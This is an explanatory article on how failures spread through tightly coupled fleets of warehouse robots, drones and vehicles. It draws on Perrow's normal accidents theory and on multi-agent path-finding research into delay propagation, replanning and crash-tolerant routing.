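# Emergent failures in tightly coupled fleets of autonomous agents

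## What makes a fleet tightly coupled, and how many agents fail together

Companies now run robots, drones and driverless cars in large groups that share space, software and human supervisors. In *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020) simulated up to 1,000 robots on one warehouse floor plan, enough to occupy 38.9% of the empty squares. Each robot received a new destination as soon as it reached the last one. At that density, a robot that stops in an aisle is in another robot's way almost at once.

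A fleet is a group of autonomous agents working at once under one operator or coordinating system. An agent is anything that picks its own next action without a person steering it, so trading programs and delivery robots both count. A fleet is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack between them. Slack is the spare time or space that lets one agent be late or out of place without affecting another. Two robots have plenty of slack if they use the same crossing ten minutes apart, but almost none if they use it one second apart.

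Tight coupling makes emergent failures possible. An emergent failure is a failure of the whole fleet that arises from how its agents interact and that one agent's fault alone cannot explain, so inspecting single machines would not reveal it. For example, a fleet has an emergent failure if one robot's battery goes flat and two hundred working robots then stand still around it. An engineer who only replaces the battery has not found out why the other robots had nowhere to go.

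### Perrow's argument and the reply to it

The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that some accidents arise from a system as a whole and not from any one of its parts. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives the full argument. Four things went wrong at the plant. According to Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), three of them had happened before, the fourth was the failure of a new safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half the core melted.

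Perrow attributed this to two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time. In one of the book's examples, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Oil leaked from a tank into the pump room beside it, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it turned to gas and exploded. No designer had linked the cargo to the engine, but the oil could reach it because the compartments were next to each other.

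The other property is tight coupling, which Perrow identifies by processes that cannot wait, steps that must come in a fixed order, only one way to reach the goal, and little to spare in supplies, equipment or people. When something fails in a tightly coupled system, people mostly have to rely on buffers that designers built in beforehand, whereas in a loosely coupled system they can often improvise a substitute.

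A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, and vice versa. A dam is tightly coupled but simple (Perrow's word is "linear"), and when part of it fails everyone can understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take an absent teacher's class. Perrow expects "normal accidents" in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, where small failures interact and defeat the safeguards, and tight coupling spreads the damage before anyone understands it. He calls these accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system, even though they are rare. Better parts and greater effort will not remove that possibility, and extra safeguards may not either, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest. If such a system could kill hundreds of people in one accident, Perrow wanted its owners to abandon it, shrink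 it, or rebuild it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

By these criteria, a warehouse fleet is a mixed case. A robot, unlike a chemical reaction, can usually wait, and it can often take another route. But each added robot leaves less room to wait and fewer detours, so the same building may be loosely coupled with fifty robots and tightly coupled with five hundred. A drone has less leeway from the start because waiting drains its battery.

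Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts gave a more hopeful account. They studied organisations that do dangerous work but have long safety records, such as aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. As Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) summarise it in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, their answer to Perrow is that an organisation can avoid system accidents by building the right habits. Its people stay preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from trouble and defer to experience. In a crisis, front-line workers may have to invent a new procedure or get round a foolish rule. Yet Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, grant that Perrow's normal-accident view appears well grounded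 in both experience and theory.

The reply's weak point is its choice of examples. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited handoffs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. The opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies looked at subunits, such as a carrier's flight operations, which need not represent the whole organisation. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, conclude that these cases seem to support Perrow more than they contradict him, because the systems are safe and are also relatively simple and loosely coupled.

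Perrow's own evidence also has flaws. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to normal accidents, yet Leveson and colleagues point out that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and that airliners seldom crash, while mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. He also changed his classification of the Fukushima meltdowns. His *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) used them as an example of the disasters that normal accidents cause. A year later the plant's owner admitted that it had ignored warnings, and Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) concluded that Fukushima had not been a normal accident, because in a normal accident everybody tries hard to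 be safe. A theory is difficult to test if its cases change category when new facts about management come out.

The claim of inevitability is therefore shaky, but the two properties are still useful for describing a fleet. Engineers largely choose how tightly coupled each design is, and they often accept tighter coupling in exchange for efficiency. Coupling should therefore be examined in a particular fleet, including its spacing and timetable, rather than in warehouses or drones as a class. Dulac and colleagues also correct Perrow, who wrote about interacting failures, by pointing out that parts that have not failed can interact in unsafe ways too.

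### Three routes to a joint failure

Two hundred robots can stop in the same minute for different reasons. In agent-to-agent spread, failure passes from one agent to the next. For example, a robot might drop a crate in an aisle, forcing the robot behind it to brake and a queue to form. In a common-cause failure, the same shock or flaw affects all the agents, as when a calendar error in a software update freezes every delivery drone at midnight. In shared-resource overload, the agents all need something limited at the same time. After a football match, for instance, three hundred driverless cars might need help from six remote operators, leaving most of the cars waiting.

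Which remedy works depends on how the failure spreads. An empty lane down the middle of a warehouse can keep a jam on one side from reaching the other, but it doesn't stop the faulty update, which reaches both sides by radio, or relieve the queue for the six operators.

Common causes also make reliability estimates misleading if they assume that failures are independent. If each of 100 robots independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that ten or more fail in the same hour is about one in 13 million. If all 100 also run the same program, and each hour there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a bug stops them all, the chance of losing ten or more rises to at least one in a thousand. Testing the robots one at a time would hardly reveal the change, since each robot's failure rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

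Spare robots that run the same program are little help against such a bug. Leveson and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had a second O-ring seal in case the first failed. The two seals' failures were not independent, and managers agreed to launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the spare seal.

A single incident can also spread in several ways, one after another. For example, a bad map update stops forty cars, which overload the remote operators with requests for help. While the stopped cars wait, they block other cars whose maps were fine. An investigator who saw only the final traffic jam would conclude that the failure spread from agent to agent and fix the wrong problem.

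### Path finding on a grid

The most exact descriptions of how agents get in one another's way come from research on multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the problem of finding routes for many agents on one map so that none collide. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, collected the standard definitions. The map is often a grid, and time runs in discrete steps. At each step every agent either waits in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one. Write *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) for the cells of two agents at step *t*. Two rules then define a collision-free plan in most of this research:

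- No two agents are in one cell at the same step, so *a*(*t*) never equals *b*(*t*).
- No two agents swap cells, so *a*(*t*+1) = *b*(*t*) and *b*(*t*+1) = *a*(*t*) are never both true. Two robots that swapped would have to drive through each other.

Most planners that search for routes let one agent enter a cell in the same step that another leaves it. Robots can then follow each other with no gap between them, so a plan can avoid collisions if every robot is on time but leave no slack for delays. A *k*-robust plan adds enough buffer that an agent can run up to *k* steps late without a collision. Researchers trace which agents delay others with a dependency graph, which records which agent's move must finish before another agent's move can start.

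The classical definition of MAPF omits much of what happens on a real warehouse floor. It assumes that every move takes exactly one step, that agents have no size or shape, and that nothing breaks down. The problem also ends once every agent has arrived, but warehouse work is continuous, so lifelong MAPF gives each agent a new destination whenever it reaches its current one.

The usual score for lifelong MAPF is throughput. *Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the average number of tasks the fleet finishes per time step. If 200 robots each take 50 steps per task, throughput is four tasks per step. Throughput can barely change even when some robots fail completely. If ten of the 200 were permanently stuck in a corner without blocking the others, it would fall only from 4 to 3.8.

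Robots can get stuck even when none of them is faulty. In a deadlock, agents wait for one another in a circle, so none can move. For example, four robots might occupy a two-by-two block of cells, each due to move clockwise into the next cell. Under the two rules above, all four may step at once. (Stern and colleagues list this rotation as a further kind of conflict, which a planner may allow or forbid.) But if each robot waits until the cell ahead is empty, none of them will ever start. An engineer who inspected each robot separately would find no fault.

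### Who chooses the routes, and what happens when an agent cannot go on

Under central planning, one program chooses routes for the whole fleet. A simple method is to rank the agents and plan for them in order. The planner reserves each cell on a high-ranking agent's path for the time when the agent will be there, and must route lower-ranking agents around these reservations. *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (2025) points out that this can leave an agent low in the order with no path.

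Li and colleagues' planner works out new paths for every agent every *h* steps and makes sure that these are free of collisions for the next *w* steps, where *w* is at least *h*. With *h* = 5 and *w* = 10, robots that miss one update still have five safe steps left, provided that all of them have kept to the timetable. This is a different kind of slack, between the fleet and its planner, and there is none if *w* equals *h*.

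With local decision-making, each agent picks its next move from what it senses and what its neighbours transmit, so no single computer can halt the whole fleet. But no agent sees the whole floor, and four robots may close a ring before any of them has the information to avoid it. Designers can also combine local and central control, for example with a central planner that sets the routes while each robot brakes by itself when something is in the way.

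Perrow found the same choice in industrial plants, and no fully satisfactory solution. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top of the organisation have the full picture. But interactive complexity requires local control, because only the people near the fault can work out what is happening. Mixing central and local control gives a fleet some of the benefits of each, but it adds a new weakness, because a robot that brakes on its own is no longer in its planned position.

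An agent that cannot continue goes into a fallback state in which it stops, hovers, lands or returns to base. A fallback that is safe for one machine may be bad for a fleet. A stopped robot is an obstacle to the others, and a hundred drones returning to base reach the same landing area together.

Containment is any design that keeps a failure from reaching more of the fleet. Perrow favoured dividing a system into modules with few links between them, like the sectors of air traffic control, so that a failure in one does not cascade into the rest. This separation suits failures that spread from agent to agent. To limit failures with a common cause, an operator can update a few agents at a time or run different software in different parts of the fleet. To handle overload, a fleet needs spare capacity or agents that can get out of the way without help.

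Most of these measures use resources every day, even if only floor space that robots leave empty, but they help only on the rare days when something goes wrong. Separation also has a less obvious drawback, which Perrow observed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981): loose coupling hinders the spread of warnings. In 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling too early, the same mistake the crew in Pennsylvania later made. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo about it, which circulated within the company for months. The manufacturer sent it to the other plants only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

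## How one robot's delay spreads through a shared plan

A collision-free plan specifies which cell each robot occupies at each step. Suppose the plan sends robot A through a crossing at step 5 and robot B through it at step 7. If A runs two steps late and B stays on schedule, both robots are in the crossing at step 7, even though the plan had no errors and B followed it exactly.

Robots run late for ordinary reasons, such as a slipping wheel, a slow radio link or a person in the aisle. Ma, Kumar and Koenig (2016) simulated such delays with 35 robots in *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities*. Each time a robot tried to move, it had some chance of staying where it was, drawn at random for each robot from between zero and one half. In one set of runs, where the robots never waited for one another, they collided on average 9 to 28 times per run on open grids with scattered obstacles,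 and 22 to 69 times in a simulated warehouse.

One remedy is lockstep, in which no robot starts step 8 until all of them have finished step 7. This prevents collisions, but a delay to one robot holds up all the others. In the first test case, lockstep took 140 steps, about twice the 68 that the robots needed when they ignored one another. It also took 23,109 messages, because every robot had to report its progress to all the others. Ma and colleagues instead had each robot wait only for robots due to use the same cell before it. This also prevented collisions and took 71 steps and 267 messages. Some fleets still run by the clock, including the drones in a later section.

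### The action dependency graph

Selective waiting needs a dependency graph, which keeps the order in which robots visit each cell and drops the clock times. An early form, the temporal plan graph, records each robot's arrivals at cells. Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, introduced the action dependency graph, which records moves instead and needs fewer messages. Later work such as *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) treats it as the standard form. A program builds it from a finished plan in three steps:

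1. List each robot's moves in order. The list can leave out planned waits, as Dunkel (2024) proved in *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework*, because the links in the next two steps already make a robot wait whenever it has to.
2. Link each move to the same robot's next move. This is the first kind of dependency: a robot cannot start to leave a cell before it has arrived there.
3. For every cell that two robots visit, link the earlier robot's move out of the cell to the later robot's move into it. This is the second kind of dependency: B cannot start to enter the crossing until A has finished leaving it.

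During execution, each robot reports to a central server when it finishes a move. The server sends a robot its next move only when every move it depends on is complete. If A is late at the crossing, B waits in front of the crossing until the server receives A's report. If A is early, B can go early too.

*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková et al., 2025) describes such a system, built with seven small robots. Each robot worked out its own position, partly from printed tags on the floor. The robots could not sense or message one another, and the server had no information about their positions, only their reports of finished moves. In many warehouses, each robot instead plans separately and reserves cells in a shared table. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* argues that the dependency graph gives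 the same guarantees as these tables.

The first of two guarantees is that robots do not collide. Two robots cannot be in the same cell, because the second may not start to enter until the first has fully left. They cannot swap cells either, because each would have to enter a cell the other had not yet left.

The second guarantee is that the fleet never deadlocks if the graph is acyclic, meaning that no chain of dependencies leads back to its own start. Suppose every unfinished move were waiting for another unfinished move. Because there are finitely many moves, following these dependencies from one move to the next would eventually lead back to a move already passed, so the graph would have a cycle. In an acyclic graph, at least one unfinished move is therefore always free to start. Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues (2020) use this in *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution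 Schedule* to prove that every robot reaches its goal, as long as there are finitely many delays and each one ends.

Some collision-free plans produce a graph with cycles. The ring of four robots described earlier gives a cycle if all four step at once, because each move depends on the move of the robot ahead. Dunkel found such cycles in some benchmark plans that had been made without taking the graph into account. The usual fix is a plan in which no robot enters a cell that another robot occupied one step earlier. Every dependency then runs from an earlier step of the plan to a later one (Tan, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *CREST*), so no chain of dependencies can form a cycle.

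### How much of a delay passes on

The graph also shows how far a delay will spread. A move starts when the last of the moves it depends on is finished. At the crossing, the slack runs from the planned end of A's move out to the planned start of B's move in. If A's delay is shorter than the slack, B does not notice it. If it is longer, B is late by the difference:

delay passed on = max(0, delay − slack)

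Suppose robot A is 6 steps late, and B has to wait for A, C for B, and D for C. B, C and D have no faults of their own.

| Robot | Slack behind the robot it waits for | Steps late | Steps late if there is no slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 11 | 24 |

The delay dies out before it reaches D if the plan has slack, but without slack even a hundredth robot would be delayed by the full amount. Zahrádka and colleagues note that in an extreme case one late move can hold up the entire fleet. A later section explains why crowding makes this more likely.

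A robot often has to wait for several others. Its delay is then the largest of the delays they pass on, not their sum, because it waits for all of them at the same time. If one robot passes on a delay of 4 steps and another passes on 1, the robot behind them is 4 steps late. The robot's own previous move is also one of the moves it waits for, so a robot that is already 5 steps late stays 5 steps late unless it has slack of its own to catch up.

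As a single delay spreads, it therefore makes more robots late, but none by more than the robot that started it. The last robot's arrival time can thus be a poor measure of the damage. In the table, if A has the longest journey, the last arrival could be 6 steps late with or without slack. Most of the experiments below instead use the sum of all the robots' travel times, which shows the difference between 11 lost steps and 24.

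### Planning for delays in advance

Planners can also build slack into the routes. A *k*-robust plan tolerates delays of up to *k* steps by keeping other robots out of a cell for *k* steps after a robot has been there. If the fleet also uses a dependency graph, the plan gives at least *k* − 1 steps of slack at every shared cell. One step is lost because the second robot waits until the first has left completely.

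A larger *k* makes journeys longer, even on days when no robot is late. Suppose ten robots drive through a doorway in single file. With *k* = 0, the last robot can pass nine steps after the first. With *k* = 3, each robot has to stay four steps behind the one ahead, so the last passes 36 steps after the first.

A large *k* can even leave a robot with no permissible route. In *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023), which applies the method to ongoing warehouse work, such a robot tries again at the next step, when the others have moved. A robot more than *k* steps late still needs a new plan. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) criticises robust planning as slow to compute and too cautious, and instead repairs an ordinary plan after a delay by making other robots wait. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing*, however, found that fleets with *k*-robust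 plans had to change their plans much less often on the way.

A *k*-robust plan treats all robots as equally likely to be late. Ma and colleagues' planner instead uses an estimate of each robot's reliability. If each attempt to move fails with probability *p*, a move takes 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, so a robot that fails half the time needs an average of two steps per cell. To estimate when a robot will reach a cell, the planner takes the latest estimated arrival among the robots that robot must wait for and adds the average time for its own move. The planner then looks for routes on which the last robot arrives early, which may mean giving a robot a longer route so that it doesn't wait behind an unreliable one.

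These estimates are too optimistic. Suppose a robot must wait for two others, each of which is equally likely to be on time or two steps late. Each is one step late on average, so the planner estimates a delay of one step. But both are on time in only a quarter of cases, and in the rest the delay is two steps, so the true average is 1.5 steps. In the first test case, the planner predicted 63 steps and the robots took 71.

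The approach also lengthens routes, because its plans forbid a robot to enter a cell in the same step that another leaves it. In the researchers' two-robot example, this lengthens the plan from four steps to five. The planner still did better than one that assumed perfect robots, which solved only two of the 20 test cases within five minutes. On those two, the plans that assumed perfect robots took 84 and 52 steps on average, against 74 and 52 for the plans that allowed for delays. Within the same time limit, the new planner solved 94% of cases with 50 robots, 10% with 150, and none with 200. It also needs to know the probabilities of delays beforehand, and these are unknown for events such as a person walking into an aisle.

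### Changing the order at a crossing

A basic dependency graph keeps to the planned order even when that order no longer makes sense. If robot A is due to cross first and is 50 steps late, robot B waits in front of an empty crossing. Letting B go first would shorten its wait, but this is not always safe.

Su, Veerapaneni and Li (2024), in *Bidirectional Temporal Plan Graph*, contrast two cases. In the first, two robots' routes share a single cell and then separate, so either robot can go first. In the second, the routes run in opposite directions through two neighbouring cells, E and F, with no room to pass. The plan sends the green robot through both cells before the blue one enters. If the blue robot enters F while the green one is still in E, each needs the other's cell and neither can ever move. Letting the robots go in order of arrival can therefore create a deadlock that the original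 plan did not contain.

Berndt and colleagues use a switchable graph, in which each dependency between two robots has a reversed version where the other robot goes first. The program must choose exactly one version, since with neither the robots could collide, and with both each would wait for the other. At every step, it looks for the choices that minimize total travel time while keeping the graph acyclic. In the corridor, reversing the order at F but not at E would create a cycle, so the program has to reverse both or neither. It can always safely keep the current order.

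The researchers tested this in simulations with 30 to 70 vehicles, stopping a random fifth of the fleet for 1 to 25 steps. Switching saved more time when the stops were longer, and it helped most with 40 vehicles. The researchers suggest that vehicles in a sparser fleet seldom get in each other's way, and that a denser fleet has too little room to change the order. Occasionally switching made things worse, mostly after short stops, when the vehicle that had moved ahead was then late itself and held up the one it had overtaken. Computing time grew exponentially with the size of the fleet and with how far ahead the program looked.

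Su and colleagues avoid this computation during the run by deciding beforehand which crossings can safely be first come, first served. They have to check the crossings in combination, because two reversals that are safe on their own may form a cycle together. Ten such crossings have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible combinations of orders, and every combination that could occur must be free of deadlock. Their method cut unnecessary waiting by 8–20% compared with a fixed order. It was never slower in 3,900 simulations, although the researchers constructed an example by hand in which it would be. *BTPG-max* (2025) develops the approach further.

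Some delays require new routes. In an example from Zahrádka and colleagues, two robots are due to drive through a narrow corridor, and the second will block the way through once it parks at its destination. If the first robot is very late, the second still cannot go ahead of it, because the first could then never get through. The only way to save time is to send the late robot through another corridor.

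### When a new plan is worth it

Replanning can find such a detour, but it takes computing time, and the new plan may be no better than the old one. The methods described so far mostly date from 2016 to 2024. In more recent work, researchers study when a fleet should replan at all.

Zahrádka and colleagues' 2025 system uses the dependency graph to monitor delays. Whenever a robot finishes a move, the server replaces the estimated finishing time with the real one and updates the expected times of all the moves that depend on it. If any robot will now have to wait for others more than two seconds longer than in the original plan, the server requests a new plan. A robot that is very late but isn't holding up any others does not trigger a new plan, because it is already on its best route and replanning would not help.

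The researchers ran 1,300 simulations on four maps with 5 to 25 robots. In each, an obstacle that the server could not detect blocked one robot's path for seven seconds. The system replanned in about a third of the runs, and in those it removed 27% of the delay that the obstacle had caused. Replanning once at a random time in the same runs removed 7%, but this is a weak baseline because a random time often falls after most of the delay has already occurred. Finding a new plan took a median of 80 milliseconds, but a few cases took up to 90 seconds. If the fleet had to stand still for that long, it would lose far more time than a seven-second obstacle is likely to cause.

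*Should I Replan?* (Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from the same group, suggests that replanning seldom helps. It reports 12,000 experiments with one temporary obstacle each. The obstacle added 5.6% to the robots' total travel time on average. The fleet's total delay was less than 11 seconds in half the runs, but more than 74 seconds in the worst 5%. Replanning at a random moment saved time in only 7% of cases, even though the planner always found the best plan for the information it had. Sometimes replanning made the delay worse, because the planner had no information about the obstacle and sent robots towards it.

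The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict from the graph how much time a new plan would save. On 3,600 test runs, it captured 94.6% of the savings that replanning could have achieved. It called for 301 new plans, of which 71 brought no real benefit, and the worst of these lost two seconds. Delays that had already happened were the most useful predictors, ahead of additional waiting, the only signal in the 2025 system.

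The 94.6% is a share of what replanning could save. Even with perfect foresight, replanning would have recovered only 29% of the added delay, on average, in the cases where it helped at all. The network's new plans recovered 22%. The tests were also mild, with at most 25 robots, one obstacle and one chance to replan per run. They used the same four maps as the training, so they do not show how well the network would work in an unfamiliar building.

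### Halting everyone or recovering locally

The server in these systems has an overview of the plan. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2025) examines what robots can do without that overview. In its model, a robot may pause without warning for up to *d* steps and then carry on.

A one-step pause by one robot can make its goal unreachable. Suppose robot A has to pass through a junction to reach its goal, and robot B's goal is the junction itself, so A is due to go first. If A pauses for one step and B carries on as planned, B may take the junction and stay there permanently, and A can never reach its goal. Deciding whether a fleet can still finish on time after a one-step pause has been proved computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case.

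The simplest safe response is to halt every robot until the paused one can continue. The robots keep their planned relative positions, and the fleet finishes late by the length of the pause. But the stop signal has to reach every robot at once, and robots on the far side of the building stop unnecessarily. In the earlier example, halting every robot makes no use of the slack. If A pauses for 6 steps, the four robots lose 24 steps in total instead of 11, and a fleet of 200 loses 1,200.

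Fioravantes and colleagues propose two local rules instead. The first covers a single pause of one step. Before a robot moves, it checks whether a late robot is in the next cell or about to enter it. If so, it lets the late robot go first, waits one step and counts as late from then on. The researchers prove that no robot has to wait twice, so the fleet finishes at most one step late. For longer pauses, each robot would have to check cells further away, up to *k* cells for *k* steps of delay, which the researchers consider unrealistic. A pause longer than the robots' designers allowed for could also lead to deadlock.

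The second rule gives every cell a counter that shows how many robots have visited it. A robot due to be a cell's third visitor enters only when the counter shows two and the cell is empty. This keeps the robots in their planned order at every cell, much as a dependency graph does, but without a server. If robots pause for a total of *k* steps, the fleet finishes at most *k* steps late, however the pauses are distributed. The delay formula gives the same limit, because each pause can count only once along any chain of waiting robots.

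No rule could guarantee a delay of less than *k* steps, since a robot with the longest journey and no time to spare finishes *k* steps late if it pauses for *k* steps. Halting every robot meets the same limit, so the proofs do not show that the last robot arrives any sooner under the local rules. The advantage of the local rules is that robots elsewhere can keep working and nobody has to alert the whole fleet. How much working time this saves depends on the slack in the plan. The study contains no experiments to measure this saving or test the counters on a real floor.

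### What the guarantees assume

The proofs about dependency graphs hold only if messages arrive. In Ma and colleagues' method, a robot counts the messages it has received from the others and moves on when it has enough. If one message gets lost, the robot waits indefinitely. It does not hit anything, but the robots behind it also stop. A slow message has the same effect as a slow robot. Where robots can coordinate only occasionally, *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding and Executing* combines the waiting rules with a *k*-robust plan, and the longer the communication delay, the larger *k* has to be. If the fleet relies on a central server and that server crashes, every robot stops after its current move.

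The second assumption is that each robot locates itself correctly. If a robot reports that it has left a cell while part of it is still inside, the server will send the next robot into it. The graph would not reveal the mistake, because it contains only reports. Zahrádka and colleagues' robots had bumpers for such cases, and stopped for five seconds after touching something before trying again. Su and colleagues assume that every robot can detect an obstacle ahead and brake by itself.

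The graph can handle a delay of any length as long as the late robot eventually moves again. If a robot breaks down for good, it never completes its next move, and no amount of slack is enough. Every robot due to use its cell later waits forever, and so does every robot that depends on one of those.

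## What happens when a robot breaks down and blocks the way

A robot that stops permanently blocks only one cell, but it can hold up robots far away. Suppose robot A breaks down ten cells short of a crossing that it was due to use before robot B. B waits at the empty crossing forever, because A never reports that it has left. The guarantee against deadlock still ensures that at least one move is free to start, but the only such move may be A's, which A can't make. The server can free the crossing by deleting A's remaining moves from the dependency graph. Any robot whose route leads through A's cell still needs a new route, which may not exist.

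In *Fault-Tolerant Offline Multi-Agent Path Planning* (2022), Okumura and Tixeuil studied how to plan for such breakdowns in advance. Earlier research on delayed robots had mostly left breakdowns out. *Offline Time-Independent Multi-Agent Path Planning*, which Okumura co-wrote, looks for routes on which robots reach their goals regardless of the order in which they move, unless they stop permanently. Other researchers study teams that lose robots, but often with a different aim. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025), for example, describes methods that reassign a lost robot's tasks to the others. Reassigning tasks does not clear a blocked aisle, and Okumura and Tixeuil note that in earlier studies of this kind, the lost robots never blocked the others.

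### Backup routes and failure detectors

In Okumura and Tixeuil's problem, up to *f* robots may crash, meaning that they stop forever without warning. No other robot can pass through a crashed robot's cell. A working robot can detect a crash only in a cell next to its own.

A central planner does all the planning in advance, giving each robot a main route, backup routes and rules for switching between them. For example, a robot in the third cell of its main route might switch to backup 2 if the robot in the next cell has crashed. A plan is a solution only if every working robot reaches its goal no matter which robots crash (up to *f* of them), where or when. If *f* is 2 or more, a backup route may need a backup of its own.

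Robots detect crashes with a failure detector. An anonymous detector reports whether a neighbouring cell is empty, holds a working robot or holds a crashed one. A named detector also identifies the crashed robot, which can help other robots choose a route. Suppose B finds a crashed robot in a central cell and can only move forward through A's goal or C's goal, where B might crash too. If the crashed robot is A, B should go through A's goal, because A will never need it. With an anonymous detector, B has to guess, and a wrong guess could leave C unable to reach its goal.

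Okumura and Tixeuil assume that both detectors are always right. A real detector might rely on heartbeats, short messages that a robot sends regularly while it is working. A robot with a broken radio would then look like a crashed one.

Robots can carry out a plan in two ways. In the synchronous model, all robots move at the same time, step by step, and the plan has to prevent collisions. In the sequential model, robots move one at a time, in an order that nobody knows in advance. Each robot avoids collisions by waiting if its next cell is occupied, so the plan has to prevent deadlocks instead.

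Any problem that can be solved in the sequential model can also be solved in the synchronous model, since the planner can make robots take turns, but the reverse is not true. In a synchronous plan, B can wait a fixed number of steps until A has cleared a narrow passage. In the sequential model, counting steps doesn't tell B where A is, so if A is out of range, B cannot tell whether A has already passed or has not yet set off. The sequential model is closer to a real fleet, because a synchronous plan relies on every working robot being on time.

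### Layouts in which no plan is safe

Some floor plans rule out a solution under either model and with either detector. Okumura and Tixeuil prove that a solution can exist only if two conditions hold:

- Every robot has a route to its goal that avoids all the other robots' goals. Otherwise it might crash on a goal that another robot still has to reach.
- For any *f* other robots, every robot has a route that avoids those robots' starting cells. Otherwise those *f* robots might all crash before they set off and shut it in.

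A dead-end aisle three cells deep, with its only entrance at cell 1, violates both:

| | Cell 1 (entrance) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (dead end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots driving in | empty | B's goal | A's goal |
| Robots driving out | empty | B's start | A's start |

If neither robot crashes, the aisle causes no trouble, because A can go in first and come out last. But if A crashes in cell 2 on the way in, B can never reach its goal, and if B crashes in cell 2 before leaving, A can never get out. A second entrance at the far end would solve both problems.

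If all robots but one may crash, the conditions amount to what researchers call a well-formed layout, in which every robot has a route that avoids all the others' starts and goals. Even a well-formed layout is not enough. If two robots have to use the same one-cell doorway, which is nobody's start or goal, the first may crash in it and block the other permanently, so no software can guarantee both journeys.

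### The difficulty of finding and checking a plan

Okumura and Tixeuil prove that finding a safe plan is NP-hard, so a method that always found one quickly could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a floor plan. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every condition in a list holds. One robot represents each variable and takes an upper route for true or a lower route for false. Another robot represents each condition and has one route for each choice that would satisfy it. The opposite choice puts that variable's robot on the route. The robots have a safe plan exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

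Checking a finished plan is co-NP-complete. One example in which crashes strand a working robot is enough to show that a plan is bad, but nobody knows of a general way to show that a plan is good with an equally short proof.

The difficulty of certifying a large fleet depends heavily on how many crashes the certificate must cover. Suppose 500 robots follow a synchronous plan for 200 steps. A single crash can happen in 500 × 200 = 100,000 ways, and a computer could simulate them all. Two crashes can happen in about 5 billion ways and three in about 166 trillion. In the sequential model, the tester would also have to allow for every order in which the robots might move. The hardness proof uses cases in which the number of crashes grows with the fleet, so it does not rule out certifying a synchronous plan against one crash. But that certificate would not cover a common-cause failure, such as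 a software bug that stops 50 robots at once.

### Resolving one crash at a time

Okumura and Tixeuil's algorithm builds up the backup routes gradually:

1. Find ordinary collision-free routes for all the robots.
2. List every crash that would block another robot's route.
3. Take the earliest one on the list. Find the affected robot a backup route that starts one cell before the obstacle and avoids the other robots' routes, including their backups.
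4. Add any new conflicts that the backup route creates to the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is empty. If a backup route cannot be found, report failure.

In the researchers' example, robot A's main route passes through cell 2 just after B has been there, and through cell 3 just after C. The algorithm first plans for B crashing in cell 2. A's backup route around B must avoid cell 6, which is on C's route, because C may be too far away to detect B's crash and would then carry on as planned. The backup passes through cell 3, where C might also crash, so it needs a backup of its own. A ends up with four routes: one for no crashes, one for B's crash alone, one for C's alone, and one for both.

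Each new backup route also restricts the other robots. C's route has to be safe whether A is on its main route or a backup, since C may not have detected the crash that made A switch. The algorithm saves some work by ignoring impossible combinations, such as one robot crashing in two places.

The obvious alternative is to give the robots completely separate routes, so that no crash can affect another robot. Tests compared the two methods on grids of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 cells, with obstacles in a tenth of the cells. They used up to 60 robots with one crash, and 15 robots with up to five crashes, with 25 test cases per setting and a 30-second time limit. The algorithm that plans backup routes solved more cases than the search for separate routes, though its lead was smaller in the sequential model. Its main routes were also shorter, so the fleet lost less time when no robot crashed. With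 more robots or more crashes, the algorithm often ran out of time or found no backup route.

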